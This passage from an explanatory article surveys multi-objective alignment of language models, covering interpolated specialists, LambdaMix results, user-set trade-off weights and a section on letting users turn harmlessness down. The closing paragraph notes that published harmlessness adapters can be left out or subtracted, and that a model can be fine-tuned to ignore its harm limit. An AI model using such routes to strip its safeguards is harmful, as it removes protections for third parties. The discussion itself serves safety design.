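The cautious answer becomes the most likely, although it is not the most likely answer under either specialist. The calculation is exact for whole responses and perfect specialists. Combining token by token is only an approximation, because the specialists may give similar probabilities to the start of a sentence but different probabilities to its possible endings.

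Developers can also guide one frozen model with reward models that score each possible next token:

p(token) ∝ π₀(token) × exp((w₁r₁(token) + w₂r₂(token))/β)

If the frozen model gives two tokens equal probability, β is 1, and the tokens' rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 2), then the first token has a probability of 38% at w = (0.5, 0.5) and 60% at w = (0.8, 0.2).

The methods differ in what a later change requires:

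| Method | Training data | For new weights | For a new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Its own responses (on-policy) | No training | A reward model and one more specialist |
| Conditional Language Policy | Its own responses (on-policy) | No training | A reward model and more joint training |
| Online DPO with weights in the prompt | Its own responses, compared in pairs | No training | A reward model and more joint training |
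| DPO for one fixed trade-off | Fixed comparisons | A complete new run | New comparisons and a new run |
| Combined predictions | Whatever the specialists used | No training | One more specialist |
| Guidance by reward models | None for the main model | No training | A reward model |

Combining predictions is slower because several networks have to run for every token. In an image-captioning test by Rame and colleagues, it did better than averaging parameters but doubled the computation. Gupta and colleagues list having to build a new set of parameters for every query as a disadvantage of interpolation. This matters for a service whose users all choose different weights, but not for one user who keeps the same setting.

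### Interpolation against separately trained models

Gupta and colleagues tested their method on two sizes of PaLM 2, trading off helpfulness against harmlessness and summary quality against factual support. With about the same amount of computation, its Pareto front was better throughout than those of rewarded soups and two prompt-based methods. It did not completely dominate a soup of two DPO models, each specialized in one reward. That soup scored highest on each single reward, but its compromises were worse because each model did badly on the other's reward.

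Karouzos and Aletras made the broadest recent comparison. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter per objective and uses a single λ to set both the mix of adapters and the weight of each reward. They tested it on three trade-offs: helpfulness against harmlessness, solving maths problems correctly against following format instructions, and, in rewriting comments, preserving the wording against revealing less about the writer. The table shows hypervolumes for three sizes of Qwen, where higher is better. Each specialist was trained at a single weight (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), and the interpolated models combine the specialists trained at 0 and 1.

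| Task and model | Interpolation | Five specialists | Weights in prompt | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, 4B | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
| Helpful and harmless, 9B | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.874 |
| Helpful and harmless, 27B | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.796 | 0.855 |
| Maths and instructions, 4B | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.656 |
| Maths and instructions, 9B | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.522 | 0.810 |
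| Maths and instructions, 27B | 0.796 | 0.830 | 0.572 | 0.890 |
| Rewriting, 9B | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.332 | 0.386 |
| Rewriting, 27B | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.353 | 0.446 |

Interpolation comes within about 0.01 of the specialists in six of the eight rows and falls clearly short in two, both with the largest model. LambdaMix usually beats both interpolation and the specialists, so matching the specialists doesn't mean reaching the true front. At equal weights, the 9B version of LambdaMix scored 5.59 on helpfulness and 8.49 on harmlessness, while the specialist trained only for those weights scored 5.04 and 7.75.

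Only part of LambdaMix's lead over the specialists comes from training on varied preferences. When Karouzos and Aletras trained the same architecture with λ fixed at equal weights, it reached 0.820 on the first task with the 9B model, which is more than half of the way from the specialists' 0.741 to the 0.874 reached with varied training. Varied training also provided most of the control over the trade-off. Changing λ afterwards moved helpfulness by 1.93 points in the model trained this way, but by only 0.12 points in the model trained with λ fixed.

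LambdaMix still interpolates at most settings, because about half of the updates after the first 50 (of 500) put nearly all the weight on one objective, and another quarter used equal weights. But its adapters were trained together, unlike the adapters in a soup.

The exception in the table is rewriting with the 9B model. The version of LambdaMix that doesn't put the rewards on a common scale reached 0.438 there, but choosing that version after seeing the test results overstates the method's performance. The rewriting test also had only 111 comments. On a fourth model, Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between specialists had the highest hypervolume on both tasks tested. The helpfulness results for that model are hard to interpret because interpolation moved the score steadily by 2.95 points, although the specialists that should be its endpoints differed by at most 0.53.

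### Do users get what they ask for?

Karouzos and Aletras counted reversals, which are steps where an objective's average score fell when its weight rose. They used eleven settings, giving ten steps, so a model that ignored the weights would have about five reversals. On the first task with the 9B model, LambdaMix had one reversal for helpfulness and none for harmlessness. The model with weights in its prompt had three for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. Three other conditioned models had four to seven on each objective, so their users had practically no control. On maths with the 27B model, LambdaMix had no reversals. Raising the weight on correctness from 0 to 1 raised accuracy from 47% to 95%, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%.

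These are averages over many prompts, but a user sees one response at a time. When someone asked the 9B model about manipulative marketing, its response scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness. A user who moved from full weight on helpfulness to equal weights would have received a response that scored lower on both objectives.

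A weight of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. LambdaMix compares eight responses to the same prompt and divides each reward by its spread among them. This puts the rewards on a common scale, but the trade-off between their original scores then varies from prompt to prompt. If harmlessness scores vary four times as much as helpfulness scores on one prompt, equal weights treat four points of harmlessness as worth one of helpfulness. On another prompt, the ratio may be the reverse. Users can adjust λ until they like the results, but they can't use it to set a fixed rate of exchange between harmlessness and helpfulness. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) avoids stated weights by conditioning the model on a user's choices between responses.

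All these scores come from reward models or automatic checks, so they don't show whether people would notice the difference or prefer the result.

### More than three objectives

Interpolation is attractive when there are many objectives because it needs only one specialist per objective, but few experiments have tested it in that setting. Rame and colleagues averaged four specialists for a helpful assistant and five for image captions. The captioning average beat the starting model on every measure except the one the starting model had been optimised for. But they mostly weighted the specialists equally, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method serves a user with unusual priorities. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives at a time, as did Gupta and colleagues.

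Averaging can also dilute improvements that don't conflict. Suppose each objective depends on its own parameter, which is 0 in the starting model and best at 1, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from 1. A model trained on all the rewards would set every parameter to 1. An equal average of two specialists sets each parameter to 0.5 and obtains 75% of the possible improvement. With five specialists it obtains 36%, and with ten it obtains 19%.

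Adding the specialists' changes instead of averaging them would avoid this when the objectives don't conflict. Karouzos and Aletras tried 25 pairs of coefficients that didn't have to add up to 1. For helpfulness and harmlessness on the 4B and 9B models, one pair was at least as good as all the others on both objectives and had a higher hypervolume than ordinary interpolation. This fits the explanation that averaging had diluted compatible improvements.

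### Serving people with different values

Vamplew and colleagues argue that multi-objective methods suit systems that serve people with differing values. Each value, such as personal freedom or social harmony, can be an objective, and each person i has a utility function uᵢ over the same objectives. When one policy affects everyone, a second function combines these utilities. For this function, Vamplew and colleagues suggest a fairness measure like the one Siddique and colleagues use, which gives the lowest utility the largest weight.

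Suppose a town's chatbot has two settings. One gives three groups of residents utilities of 9, 9 and 2, and the other gives each group 6. The first has the higher average, 6.7. But if the lowest utility has a weight of 0.6, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.1, the first setting scores 4.8 and the second scores 6. If the chatbot can use a different setting for each group, it doesn't have to compromise between them.

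This case rests on what such methods could do, since Vamplew and colleagues know of no agent that combines several values with the preferences of several people. They say a lack of suitable human feedback is a major obstacle. The best dataset they found contains ratings on several attributes, including factuality and safety, and records how much each person cares about them, but all its content is in English and its participants are online workers. Combining datasets is difficult because different datasets label different attributes. Vamplew and colleagues also warn that treating every person as a separate objective could produce far more objectives than current algorithms can handle. They say innovations such as interpolation may help, but the dilution of improvements gives reason to doubt this.

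Rame and colleagues add that a model tailored to its user may reinforce the user's biases and narrow the information the user sees. They support personalisation within limits that the developers set.

### Letting users turn safety down

If harmlessness is one of the adjustable objectives, a user can set its weight to zero. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge this problem and recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting the settings where necessary.

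The simplest restriction is a minimum weight on harmlessness, but with any minimum below 1, a response can be helpful enough to outweigh its harm. Suppose the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness sum to 1, a refusal scores 1 on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness, and dangerous instructions score 9 and −10. The refusal has the higher weighted sum only if the weight on harmlessness is above about 0.35. If the instructions score 20 on helpfulness instead, the weight has to be above about 0.56.

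A constraint doesn't have this weakness. The developers fix a limit c on harm and let users adjust only the other weights:

maximise w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂] + … subject to E[harm] ≤ c

During training, the algorithm can raise the penalty for harm when average harm exceeds c and lower it when average harm is below c. The penalty has to depend on the user's weights, because a penalty strong enough at equal weights may be too weak for a user who wants maximum helpfulness.

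A limit on average harm still permits rare, severely harmful responses. If dangerous responses score 50 for harm and all others score 0, a limit of 0.5 allows one dangerous response in a hundred. For severe harm, developers should therefore limit the probability that a response's harm score exceeds a threshold, and block responses that a separate check identifies as exceeding it. Both measures are only as reliable as the model that judges harm.

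Developers also have to test the settings between the extremes. With the 4B model, LambdaMix's average harmlessness fell in three of the ten steps that raised the weight on harmlessness, so the setting with the lowest weight may not be the most harmful.

Some caution is worth leaving adjustable, because a model that refuses too readily is little use to a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder. Developers can split harmlessness into two objectives, as the traffic planners did with pollution. Users could adjust the first, which would cover how many warnings they receive, how blunt the answers are and how much risk they accept for themselves. The second would cover help with harming other people, and it would fall under the fixed limit because the people affected can't change the settings.

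The limit works only while the developers control the settings. If they publish the adapters, anyone can leave out the one for harmlessness or subtract it from the model. If they instead publish a single model trained under the limit, there is no separate adapter to remove, but someone with access to the model's parameters could still fine-tune it to ignore the limit.
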